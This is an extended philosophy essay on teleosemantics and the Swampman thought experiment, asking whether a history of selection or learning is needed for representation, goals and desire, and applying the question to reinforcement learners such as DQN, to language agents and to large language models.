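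Her conclusion is easier to accept for some thoughts than for others. Papineau grants that a swamp copy of himself may not be able to think about his wife Rose or Nelson's Column, because it has never encountered either. But he finds it odd, at first sight, to deny that the copy can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in or the attraction of a dry bank. If this is right, Ben's copy might lose his wish about the Blue Jackets, a particular team the copy has had no contact with, but keep his wish for dry socks.

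### Representation as a natural kind

Papineau's 2022 paper is the most careful attempt to explain why history should matter, and it starts by comparing representation with water. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks, tastes and feels like water but has a different chemical make-up, and many philosophers agree that it wouldn't be water. Papineau says we recognise representation, like water, by its surface features, chiefly that certain inner states prompt behaviour suited to the circumstances. We then discover by investigation that a history of selection lies behind it. Swampman has the surface features without the history, so on this view he is a fake representer, as XYZ is fake water.

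Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. We identify water with H2O because being H2O explains water's familiar features. Covering 71 per cent of the earth is also true of water, but it doesn't explain those features, so it isn't what water is. Schulte argues that a history of selection can't explain the features of representation either, because what a brain state does now depends on what the state is like now, and Swampman's states do everything that Davidson's do. The 2024 paper *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* applies a related charge to teleosemantics, that it is a mistake to use evolution to explain what happens in an individual.

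Papineau replies that Schulte has mistaken what history is supposed to explain. The members of a natural kind share many properties that don't cause one another. Water's density doesn't cause its electrical conductivity, and a horse's mane doesn't cause its hooves. When properties regularly occur together without causing one another, they presumably have a common cause. He thinks most kinds have a single "super-explanatory" property that accounts for all the others, and that this property is the essence of the kind.

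The essence of a kind can lie outside its members. All copies of *Moby-Dick* open with the same words because printers copied them from one original. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, wide mouths and the ability to swoop, but these shared features have no common origin. Selection shaped each group separately for catching insects in flight, and Papineau takes that selection to be the essence of the kind they form.

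He thinks that representation is a kind of this last sort. Across the animal world, representational systems tend to share five features:

- One part of the system forms inner states that match the circumstances, and another part responds to them with suitable behaviour.
- The system has a whole range of such states. A frog has different ones for insects in different directions and at different distances.
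- It can form the same state in response to varied stimuli. A monkey can recognise a leopard from several angles, in poor light or half hidden.
- It builds up some states from others, for instance by detecting edges and distances before working out a shape.
- Conditioning adjusts both what sets off a state and what the animal does in response.

An animal with one of these features usually has the rest. Inheritance from a single ancestor can't explain this, since complex eyes alone evolved independently dozens of times. Papineau concludes that selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances repeatedly produced the whole cluster, and that this selection is therefore the essence of representation.

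This largely answers Schulte. The wiring of Davidson's brain explains why it now has certain dispositions, but the wiring of one brain can't explain why systems that recognise things from many angles also tend to learn by conditioning. A shared history might. Schulte himself suggested another way to defend teleosemantics. Our ordinary idea of belief may already include a standard that false beliefs fail to meet, with selection explaining where that standard comes from. Papineau doubts this. Our knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but that gives nobody a reason to hit people, and theories that don't appeal to history can also distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

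His defence, though, makes the essence of representation depend on an empirical claim, that a history of selection is what all the systems with this cluster have in common. A real Swampman could refute that claim, although an imaginary one can't. Papineau also concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation operates today, and that philosophers can profitably analyse representation through functions without any commitment to the past. On his view, history determines which things belong together, but we may not need it to understand any one of them.

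### Can a theory do without the past?

Anyone who is sure that Swampman wants to get out of the water needs a theory on which he does. The simplest is success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927 and was revived by Jamie Whyte in 1990. On this theory, a belief is true in exactly those circumstances in which the actions it prompts will satisfy the believer's desires, and a state that sends Swampman to the dry bank and fades when he sits down there is a desire to sit on the bank.

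Success semantics identifies a desire by what it typically leads to, but in the first minute of Swampman's life none of his states has typically led to anything. We have to ask what they would lead to in suitable surroundings, which brings back Millikan's question about which surroundings are suitable. Success semantics also has trouble with the original Ben. His wish for the Blue Jackets to win doesn't cause their victories, so the theory handles Swampman's wish for a dry seat better than an ordinary fan's wish for a win.

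Marshall Abrams, like Bence Nanay, explains functions through what helps organisms flourish now. Nanay applies this to the states that immediately guide action. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its position, size and weight. For Nanay, a state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to your fitness. Swampman reaches for cups as successfully as anyone, so on this account his states represent these properties too.

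The first horn of Hundertmark's dilemma for such theories is that they let states lose their content too easily. An animal in a breeding programme might be so well protected that nothing it did could affect its fitness. If its actual surroundings count, then Nanay's theory implies that the states guiding its movements have no content and that it never acts. Timothy Schroeder's theory has the same problem with blindfolded people. It requires the visual system to be disposed to correct its representations when they don't match the world. A blindfolded person's visual system can't do this, yet people can have vivid visual images in the dark.

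A defender can say that the disposition is still there and the circumstances merely mask it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions. The standard conditions for a visual system include light, healthy eyes, and nerves that connect them to the right parts of the brain. These conditions describe a system working as designed, which is how Hundertmark brings past selection back in. Similarly, Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that all the mainstream accounts that supposedly do without history rely on it somewhere, for example in the idea of a species' natural habitat.

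Michael Tye once proposed a definition of normal conditions that would cover Swampman. A thing's normal conditions are those it was designed for or, if it has no design, those in which it has settled and is doing well. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, objects that a state's content would then change too easily. If an animal flees from harmless slithery creatures, it wastes energy, so the state that makes it flee contributes nothing to its doing well and has no content. If the creatures then catch a disease that is deadly to the animal, the state gains content because fleeing now protects the animal, although nothing in the animal or its behaviour has changed.

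This objection, which Peters raises against Tye's theory of consciousness, is a serious problem for that theory, since it is hard to believe that an animal could become conscious because its neighbours fell ill. It is less of a problem for a theory of content alone, because many philosophers already accept that what a state is about can depend on the surroundings. Hundertmark says his opponents must provide a standard that Swampman could meet without a past, and Tye's proposal, though rough, provides one.

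### Real creatures in Swampman's position

Papineau's defence relies on Swampman being imaginary, but Peters argues that creatures like him have existed. He starts at a time before any animal had representations, when a random mutation gives one animal, C1, a new inner state. The presence of some object, say a snake, triggers this state, which makes C1 behave in a way that helps her survive. She therefore has many offspring, and they inherit the state.

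Teleosemanticists can say that the state represents snakes in the offspring, where it has a very short history of selection, but they must say that it represents nothing in C1, where it has no such history. Yet C1 and her offspring do exactly the same thing when a snake appears. There must have been a first animal to have each type of representation, so many creatures have been in C1's position. Peters anticipates the objection that evolution works gradually and that no animal suddenly acquires a representation. He answers that even a gradual process must contain a first representational state, however little it differed from what came before.

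Graham Macdonald raised a related worry in 1989. If C1's state represents nothing, its survival value can't have come from representing anything. Selection then preserves a state that represents nothing, and it is unclear how preserving that state could make it represent something.

The argument damages Papineau's 2001 position more than his later one. In 2001 he claims only that selected states play the role of beliefs and desires in the real world, and C1's state seems to play such a role without selection. By 2022 he identifies representation by a cluster of five features, and C1 has at most the first. She can't yet build one representation from others or recognise a snake from any angle. Animals that acquire a new type of representation much later do have the other features, but an older, selected mechanism may well produce the new state and give it a derived function. C1 therefore shows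 that the kind has blurred edges, which Papineau allows, but not that the cluster ever arises without selection.

### Swampman in the laboratory

Some philosophers would rather reject the example. Millikan reports, partly as a joke, that biologists laugh at Swampman because large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when their ingredients happen to collide, and living things have to build them through long chains of reactions. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story undermines itself because Davidson ignored the consequences of Swampman's appearing suddenly and in a different place from the original.

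Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends the example by proposing a different use for it. He agrees with Millikan that we can't learn what representation is by examining Swampman as a specimen of it, but he thinks we can use Swampman as scientists use an unnatural experiment. To find out what a frog responds to when it catches prey, researchers show it cardboard shapes. Nobody rejects the experiment because cardboard isn't a kind of fly. If the frog still snaps at a moving shape without wings or legs, it probably doesn't rely on wings or legs to detect prey. In the same way, we can take away a person's history and see whether psychological explanations still work.

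Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, with neither team knowing which of the two it has. Both teams run memory tests, scan brains, track eye movements and build models that refer to what the subject represents. He can't think of any way the second team would do worse. Its models would predict its subject's behaviour just as well and be equally useful to a doctor. If so, explanations of this sort don't rely on a history of selection, and a definition of representation that fits the concept's role in science should leave history out. He restricts the claim to explanations of how people remember, perceive and find their way about. A history of selection obviously matters for explaining how the brain evolved.

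An experimenter who removes something has to check that nothing else has taken over its job, as one part of a brain may do after damage to another. Richmond considers this and sees nothing that could stand in for Swampman's missing history, especially since neither team knows which subject it has. But their ignorance may stand in for it, because the second team takes Swampman for a human being. When he misjudges a distance, they call it an error because they know what human vision is for and how it usually performs, and that standard comes from a species with a history. If they knew where he came from, they could still predict everything he did, but Millikan would ask what entitled them to call any of it a mistake.

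Papineau's own explanation of why history is worth knowing gives Richmond some support. Suppose somebody now uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If you knew all its causal powers, you would learn nothing more about them from its past. Since you don't, it helps to know that someone designed it as a bicycle, because this explains the quirks that make it a poor spinning wheel. This is a sensible reason to care about history, but it makes history useful as evidence, and less useful the more we know about the mechanism. To show that history is constitutive, Papineau needs his later argument about natural kinds.

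### If the world were full of swamp creatures

Papineau thinks that argument works only if exceptions are few. In 2001 he wrote that science could dismiss a few real exceptions for the sake of a simpler theory, much as chemists might say that a rare liquid made of slightly different molecules only seemed to be water. If there were many actual Swamppeople, however, the theory would be false. The 2022 paper repeats the point. If the world had contained many swamp creatures, selection would not have been common to all representers, and scientists could not have maintained that it was the essence of representation.

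Papineau does not apply this condition to AI systems, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use his theory against them. AI systems are real and numerous. An image-recognition network already has some features of the cluster. It has different inner states for different objects, recognises a dog from many angles, and picks out edges before whole shapes. Suppose engineers build systems with all five features, including inner states that guide behaviour and keep adjusting through reward. A critic might want to say that, because these systems lack a history of selection, they only seem to represent anything.

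Whether the systems lack a selection history depends on what counts as selection. Papineau takes a fairly broad view. He accepts the selection of neural connections within a single life, and in 2001 he suggested that a silicon brain implant designed by a technician would have a selectional history "of a sort", because the technician's beliefs and desires have such histories. If training counts too, the systems meet the condition and the critic's complaint fails. If it doesn't, many things now have the cluster without the history, which Papineau said would refute his theory. The critic can still deny that the systems really have the cluster, but that is a claim about how they work now.

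One could reasonably reply that a word can keep its meaning when lookalikes become common. Jewellers sell a lot of cubic zirconia, which looks like diamond, and nobody has concluded that diamond isn't carbon. If a factory made XYZ by the tonne, we might still call it fake water. Papineau's concession is about a world that had always contained swamp creatures, whereas "desire" arguably acquired its meaning from humans and other animals before there were any machines to consider. But cubic zirconia differs from diamond in density and in how well it conducts heat, which is how jewellers detect it. The more of the whole cluster machines share, the weaker this comparison becomes, and the more insisting on the original examples looks like a choice about how to use a word.

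Under Papineau's own principle, we should also look for a common cause if animals and trained networks both turn out to have the cluster, since this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Feedback about success may have shaped both, as selection shaped both bats and swallows. Or the networks may have acquired the cluster from material that people produced, more as a new edition of *Moby-Dick* gets its words from an old one. Either explanation refers to the past, so history could remain part of the essence of representation even if the kind grew to include machines.

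The comparison between Swampman and an AI system fails when we consider how each came to exist. Millikan's case against Swampman depends on his resembling us by accident. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post that discusses the example with AI safety in mind, mostly just denies that his thoughts refer to anything, on the grounds that he could exist only through a thermodynamic miracle. But engineers produced the shop's sales agent by training it repeatedly until it did what people wanted. A philosopher can therefore agree with Millikan that Ben's copy wants nothing and still need a separate argument to show that the agent wants nothing, since the copy has no history and the agent has one whose relevance is in dispute.

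## A trained game player and its copy: learning as a condition of having goals

Fred Dretske thought that learning is what makes something an agent, yet he concluded that nothing artificial could be intelligent. His view of learning should count in favour of a trained network, which, unlike Swampman, has a past that consists almost entirely of learning.

For Dretske, an action is a piece of behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B is an action only if it comes about in the following way:

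- The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A bird's visual system goes into a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring and finds that it tastes good. After some repetition, the visual state triggers pecking. This connection formed partly because the state correlated with red pellets. If the state had occurred with gravel as often as with food, pecking would have brought few rewards and the connection might never have formed. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, or even that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that the bird pecks because of what the state is about.

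The third condition makes the theory historical. A chance duplicate of the bird would peck just as reliably, but the correlation would have played no part in wiring its brain.

According to Butlin, Dretske (1993) used this theory in *Can intelligence be artificial?* to argue that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be such a product. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in a 1988 book.

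The first premise treats humans and machines alike, since a person who came off an assembly line with all her dispositions in place would fail its condition too. The problem is the second premise, which is wrong if Dretske meant that machines don't learn. He may instead have meant that nobody manufactures what a machine learns for itself, so the resulting intelligence isn't artificial. In that case a trained network can be intelligent, and he was objecting only to the word "artificial".

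*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) questions the argument on different grounds, distinguishing between acquiring a new state that represents something and already having a state that later comes to represent something. Engineers could therefore load a machine with states that are "destined" to acquire particular contents later. Evolution arguably does this for the bird, whose visual system could already pick out red things before the bird met a pellet.

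### Why learning, if evolution or design could do the same?

The usual reply to Daniel Dennett's question is that thermostats and some plants would then be agents. Dretske himself discussed the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state of the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but hardly anyone would say that thought controls the change.

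This reply is weak, because thermostats and flowers lack many things besides learning. Butlin suggests a better one, borrowed from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An agent should be autonomous, in the sense that its behaviour doesn't depend wholly on information that its designers, or whatever else formed it, put in at the start. This gives a reason to require learning in organisms as well as machines. A newborn's sucking reflex would not count as an action, but a toddler's taking a biscuit from the tin would.

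Butlin admits that the requirement needs more defence, but he grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument. He wants to add a further condition.

### A classifier and a game player

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gives every category a probability, and gradient descent then adjusts its weights to make the correct label more likely. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity inside the network occurs when the picture shows a panda and causes the output "panda". Training preserved this causal link because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions, just as the bird does. Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing a goal. It has the function of classifying pictures, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

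DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, is a program that reached human-level play on Atari video games in 2015. It receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves a human player could make with a joystick, and gets the change in score as its reward.

To choose between moves, DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on playing. After each move, the learning algorithm works out the temporal-difference error:

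> R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes Q(s, a) in the direction of the error.

Suppose a player stands in a corridor with a coin on the left and a key on the right. Taking the coin scores 10 points and ends the round. Taking the key scores nothing, but the key opens a chest. Opening the chest scores 100 points and ends the round. The discount factor γ is 0.9, each update corrects half of the error, and every estimate starts at zero.

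In the first round the player happens to take the key. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no estimate changes. The player then opens the chest. No rewards can follow, so the error is 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, and the estimate for opening the chest rises to 50.

In the second round the player takes the key again. This time the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, and the estimate for taking the key rises to 22.5, although the key itself has never scored a point. The estimate for the coin can't rise above 10. A player that picks the action with the higher estimate will now walk past the coin, and with practice its estimate for the key will approach 90. (DQN stores its estimates in the weights of a network and not in a table, but credit passes backwards in the same way.)

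The player takes the key because of what the key leads to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and AlexNet's training lacks it. AlexNet's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, the training would still only compare each answer with the picture's label.

On Butlin's "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if:

- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
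- that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

All agents in this sense have goals, and nothing else does.

This rests on a view about which histories create standards of success. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting both natural selection and learning from feedback, since both can build complex systems that bring about results reliably. Lasting because of one's effects isn't enough. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Neither selection nor learning has to copy anything in the individual system, so training can give a network's features functions even though gradient descent only adjusts weights. Goals require more than functions, and they belong to the system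 as a whole, because the whole player, rather than any single connection in its network, takes the key, opens the chest and collects the points.

### How much the rule covers

Other kinds of reinforcement learning also qualify. The R-Max algorithm keeps tables of what tends to follow each action and how much reward each situation brings, then chooses actions by looking several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many rounds and averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin excludes a robot programmed to get through a particular maze efficiently, because it has learned nothing. He also excludes most programs for "bandit" problems, in which a player has to find which of several slot machines pays out the most, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the player faces next.

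Dretske's bird looks rather like a player of slot machines, since its pecks are rewarded at once. If its pecking is an action and the program's lever-pulling isn't, the difference must lie in how the bird learns. The bird could presumably have learned to credit a peck with a reward that came three steps later, though it never needed to do so to get the pellets. So the instrumental view seems to require that the process shaping behaviour have the right history, but not that each piece of behaviour has exercised every part of that process. The function theory of desire requires something similar of Ben's wish that the Blue Jackets win.

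Monte Carlo control raises Dennett's question again. It passes Butlin's test without representing which situations its actions lead to, because it only adds up the rewards that follow them. Natural selection also works on totals, counted in offspring, and it can favour behaviour that helps an animal months later, as when a young squirrel buries nuts before it has seen a winter. Selection is much cruder, since it works on one total per lifetime and doesn't separate the effects of individual acts. But when the squirrel buries its first nut, the behaviour fails Butlin's test at an earlier stage, because the squirrel hasn't learned it. Here the test is stricter on an animal than on a machine because it requires learning, a requirement Butlin took from Dretske without fully defending it.

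### The copy and the frozen player

Suppose engineers record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same move in every situation. In the corridor, the copy takes the key. It was trained only to match DQN's moves, so the chest played no part in that training. If DQN had always gone for the coin, the copy would have learned to do that just as readily.

Butlin concludes that the copy is not an agent, because its own learning never responded to the value of the key. That value explains the copy's move only indirectly, by explaining why DQN's moves were in the training data.

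Engineers sometimes stop training a system once it plays well enough, then run it with fixed weights. Butlin thinks that a system frozen in this way is still an agent. He prefers to begin with actions and define them by their causes. On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after the learning stops. The alternative is to define agents as things with the capacity to learn in the right way, but then an untrained network that picked moves at random would already be an agent, and the frozen system would no longer be one.

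Butlin's focus on causes rather than the capacity to learn gives the right answer about people. If an illness took away a chess player's ability to learn anything new, she would still be trying to win. Swampman can learn as well as anybody, so if capacity were enough, he would be an agent as soon as he left the swamp. Because Butlin looks to causes instead, he accepts that Swampman is not yet an agent.

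It is harder to accept that the frozen DQN has a goal and its copy has none, when both make the same moves on the same screens. An alternative is to look at what happens inside a system as it acts. Butlin replies that this would not separate DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning as it runs. That is a good reply to anyone already sure that DQN has a goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) does look at internal processes, and defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. R-Max would probably pass this test. DQN stores how good each move is but not what the move leads to, so it and its copy would probably both fail. Anyone who accepts that result can use the test to tell agents from other things without asking about their past.

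Now suppose an engineer copies the frozen DQN's weights to a second computer. Butlin says that by "systems" he means particular implementations of algorithms, and the implementation on the second computer has never undergone any training. Yet it would be strange if the first computer pursued a goal and the second, running the same file, did not. The natural answer is that the weights carry the effects of DQN's training. But the supervised copy's weights also carry effects of that training, though less directly. Butlin would have to explain why copying the mechanism preserves agency when reproducing its behaviour doesn't.

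Ruth Millikan's theory allows copies to inherit functions. Engineers made the supervised copy because DQN's moves scored well, so on her theory the copy's dispositions may have the function of scoring points. Butlin could agree and still deny that the copy has a goal, for the same reason that he denies that the heart has one.

### A habit learned by imitation

Nora soaks dried beans overnight. Her mother always did, and Nora picked up the habit as a child without wondering why. Soaking makes beans cook faster, but Nora has never cooked unsoaked beans, so she has had no chance to find this out.

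On the instrumental view, Nora's soaking is like the copy's taking the key. The usefulness of soaking may explain why someone in her family started doing it, but it played no part in how Nora learned it. So her soaking would not be an action aimed at quicker cooking. Nora is still an agent, because she does many other things for their results, and Butlin notes that not everything an agent does is an action. The same rule therefore applies to her habit and the copy's move, but the copy does nothing else that would make it an agent.

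Most people would say that Nora soaks the beans in order to make dinner. A defender of Butlin can explain this by saying that people seldom copy others without regard to results. Nora has probably learned that her mother's methods tend to turn out well, and she copies them for that reason. If so, her habit comes from a process that is sensitive to results. If she had learned no such thing, and would soak the beans even with no thought of eating them, it would be less natural to credit her with a goal. The same defence could apply to a machine if reinforcement had taught it when copying an expert works well.

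A human who resembled the supervised copy would have learned everything by imitation and nothing by trying things out. Nobody grows up like that, so we have no firm judgement about such a person to set against Butlin's verdict on the machine. His claim is about what a goal is, and whether imitation also makes behaviour worse evidence of a mind is a separate question.

### Do humans have a second way of having goals?

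Butlin adds a qualification that could undermine this even-handedness. His account covers "just one of the ways" in which human activities can have goals. He does not mean it to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

This could exempt Nora from the learning test, since she might have the goal of a good dinner just by having it in mind, whatever the origin of her habit. If a machine that failed the test had no similar alternative, the theory would in effect hold machines to a stricter standard than humans.

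In later work, however, Butlin allows machines other routes to agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he assumes that there are several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. He also says the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience is that humans and other animals are reinforcement learners too. If so, people would get their minimal agency in much the same way as DQN.

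A fan's loyalty may have a similar origin. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines someone who starts out with an innate liking for athletic displays and for time with his father and friends. Through attachment, the Detroit Lions, an American football team, become a source of reward for him. Sripada stresses that the underlying reward function has to come from something other than learning, such as a designer for a machine or biology for a person. If this is right, the fact that DQN never chose to care about the score is no objection to it. But Sripada leaves open whether people really work this way.

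Language agents are a better test of the second route, because their goals can be written down. A language agent is a language model joined to software that gives it a memory, ways of acting and often a list of goals. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Butlin says it isn't obvious that such systems are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarises his 2024 answer. He now defines an agent as anything that can produce outputs explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. This means that it modifies itself in response to information about its goals and so gets better at reaching them over several steps.

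The test case is Smallville, a virtual town from 2023 with 25 characters, each a language agent. At every step, the software gives the language model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, prompts it for the character's next action, and carries that action out. From time to time it also prompts the model to draw general lessons from recent memories, and stores those too. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and collected their suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents. He is even more confident about Reflexion, a system built to evaluate its own attempts and use what it finds. In both cases the learning that matters can take place in stored text, with no change to the network's weights, so a history is still required but can be very short.

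Butlin grants that these agents are a step closer to having desires than animals or ordinary reinforcement learners are, because they represent their goals explicitly, which is therefore not unique to humans. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for desire, citing Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios without seeing any good in it. He adds two conditions. The way a system selects its actions must be subject to a standard of success, which is whether the actions serve its objectives. The system must also acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent. A common reward signal, frustration when desires conflict, or reflection on which desires to keep could help with this. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but never on their goals.

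This second condition requires a desire to have a certain kind of history, and most theories of human desire require nothing like it. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* asks whether Butlin has independent reasons for the condition or has tailored it to get the verdict he wanted. The radio man example gives it only partial support. His urge seems defective because it is now cut off from everything else he cares about, and it would be just as isolated if it had come from years of reflection. A further argument is needed to show that desire requires a past that promoted coherence, rather than only coherence in the present.

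The condition concerns the processes by which desires come and go, and ordinary people plainly have such processes. Ben's devotion to the Blue Jackets might fade if the games began to bore him or if he lost his job because he followed the team on the road. The condition isn't biased against machines, since it doesn't require biology, and a language agent that revised its goals when they clashed could meet it too. In the abstract of a forthcoming chapter, *Desire in AI*, on PhilPeople, Butlin suggests that AI cases can help us evaluate proposed conditions for desire. We have to test the conditions against human cases too, so a condition we adopt because it excludes Smallville must still admit the human desires we are sure about.

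History matters less when the subject is feeling. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a conscious state must do to feel good or bad. He proposes that it should pick out something present or imagined and motivate the system to pursue, repeat or avoid it. Perhaps it should also feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly. He suggests that DQN's estimates are more like feelings of motivation because they come at the end of its evaluation. He considers AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, more promising because it evaluates possible future positions while it plays. He notes that it needs no reward signals or learning at that stage.

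These conditions concern what a state does, and Butlin argues that conscious experiences depend on internal features, against the view that only living things could qualify. That makes his verdict on Swampman harder to believe. If internal features are enough for feeling, Swampman could find the cold water unpleasant in his first second of existence and climb out because of it. But on the 2022 account, he would not yet have performed an action.

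## Language models and the demand for the right kind of selection

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a long history of training, but critics argue that it is the wrong kind of history. Developers first trained the model to predict text and then to produce text that people approved of. According to the critics, neither process connected the model's internal states to the world that the text describes.

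Most papers in this dispute are about representation and hardly mention goals, but their conclusions matter for goals too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Someone with no way of representing chocolate couldn't want it, although she might have a craving that chocolate happened to relieve. Similarly, if the state that guides pricing in the shop's sales agent represents only how the word "sales" is used in English prose, the agent may have a goal about words, but it doesn't have the goal of selling more umbrellas.

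A mental state can be about something without being a desire, as with the owner's belief that sales fell in March. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire combines internal representations with dispositions to act. They are confident that language models have the representations, but leave open whether the models have dispositions stable enough to count as wanting anything.

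### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein begin with Karen Neander's example of toads. Small, dark, moving objects cause a certain perceptual state in toads. Toads with this state caught more flies, so natural selection preserved it, and Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training similarly tends to preserve arrangements of a network's weights that reduce the loss, so an arrangement has the function of doing whatever it does to reduce the loss.

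They admit that training, unlike natural selection, doesn't rely on random variation. But they don't think this matters, since both processes give us a standard for telling normal performance from abnormal. Human learning supports their view. A piano teacher who places a pupil's thumb on the right key leaves little to chance, but the resulting habit still has the function of hitting the right note.

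*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts that training is selection through learning, and that a model can therefore misapply a concept. Researchers artificially strengthened the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude then described its own physical form as the bridge. This description is a mistake by the standard that Claude's training set.

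However, a function that comes from reducing pre-training loss might concern only next-word prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can help a model predict better, since a grasp of physics would help it predict the words in a physics textbook. This is plausible, but it leaves open which states training preserved because they tracked the world, and how we could find out.

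### Selection for carrying information about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a more detailed argument. They ask how a network that only transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers, could have internal states that are about anything outside language, regardless of how people interpret its outputs. They propose two conditions:

- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
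- A process of selection, which may be evolution, learning or training, preserved the state because it carried that information.

The first condition is easy to meet. People who live with dogs write about dogs, so a network trained on their sentences carries information about dogs. But the mud on a boot also carries information about the path the wearer took, without representing that path. The second condition is meant to exclude cases like this.

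To show that language models can meet the demand for the right kind of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word or word fragment, from any ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Their best evidence comes from the later stages of training. Suppose developers show judges pairs of answers and ask which answer in each pair is more accurate. In one pair, both answers fluently describe boiling water on the top of Everest, but one gives a temperature of 100°C and the other a temperature well below that. The judges prefer the second, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like it more likely. This strengthens whatever internal states led to the right answer. If they led to it by carrying information about how water behaves at altitude, carrying that information becomes their function.

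The model can get such questions wrong without its states losing this function. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects where the judges emphasised accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes have the same effect. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network with limited capacity may predict text better by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a second program could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity so that a disc changed sides, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.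 Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the activity has the function of tracking the board. They add that Othello has strict rules, unlike most conversation, so pre-training probably has this effect only in limited domains.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that models can have indirect causal links to the world, but doubts that training gives them functions that involve the world. He finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since it is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having meaningful internal states, which many simple animals have. This seems right, since a minor step can have a large effect, as when a signature adds almost nothing to a contract's text but changes what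 counts as breaking the agreement.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is as strict about machines as Millikan's and Papineau's theories are about people. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one, and conclude that this "Swamp LLM" represents nothing. They also imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned model. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but would lack the content that the fine-tuned model got from human preferences. Two models with identical weights could therefore differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat history as a constitutive requirement of content, and they think that many current models meet it.

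### Selection for text and for human belief

Other philosophers accept that training is selection but draw a different conclusion about what it selects for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) applies this reasoning to goals, arguing that because developers train a model "from start to finish" to predict tokens, any implicit intentions the model has are intentions to predict the missing token.

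The same argument would give the wrong answer about humans. Natural selection favoured our ancestors, from start to finish, for leaving descendants, but it doesn't follow that Ben, the hockey fan, really intends to leave descendants when he cheers for the Blue Jackets. A system may aim at something other than what it was selected for. The description of training is also too simple, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers and often has no correct next word to compare them with. The paper separately argues that models process information very differently from people, but that argument concerns how models work now, not how they were selected.

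*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a more careful case within teleosemantics. It concludes that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related claim that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

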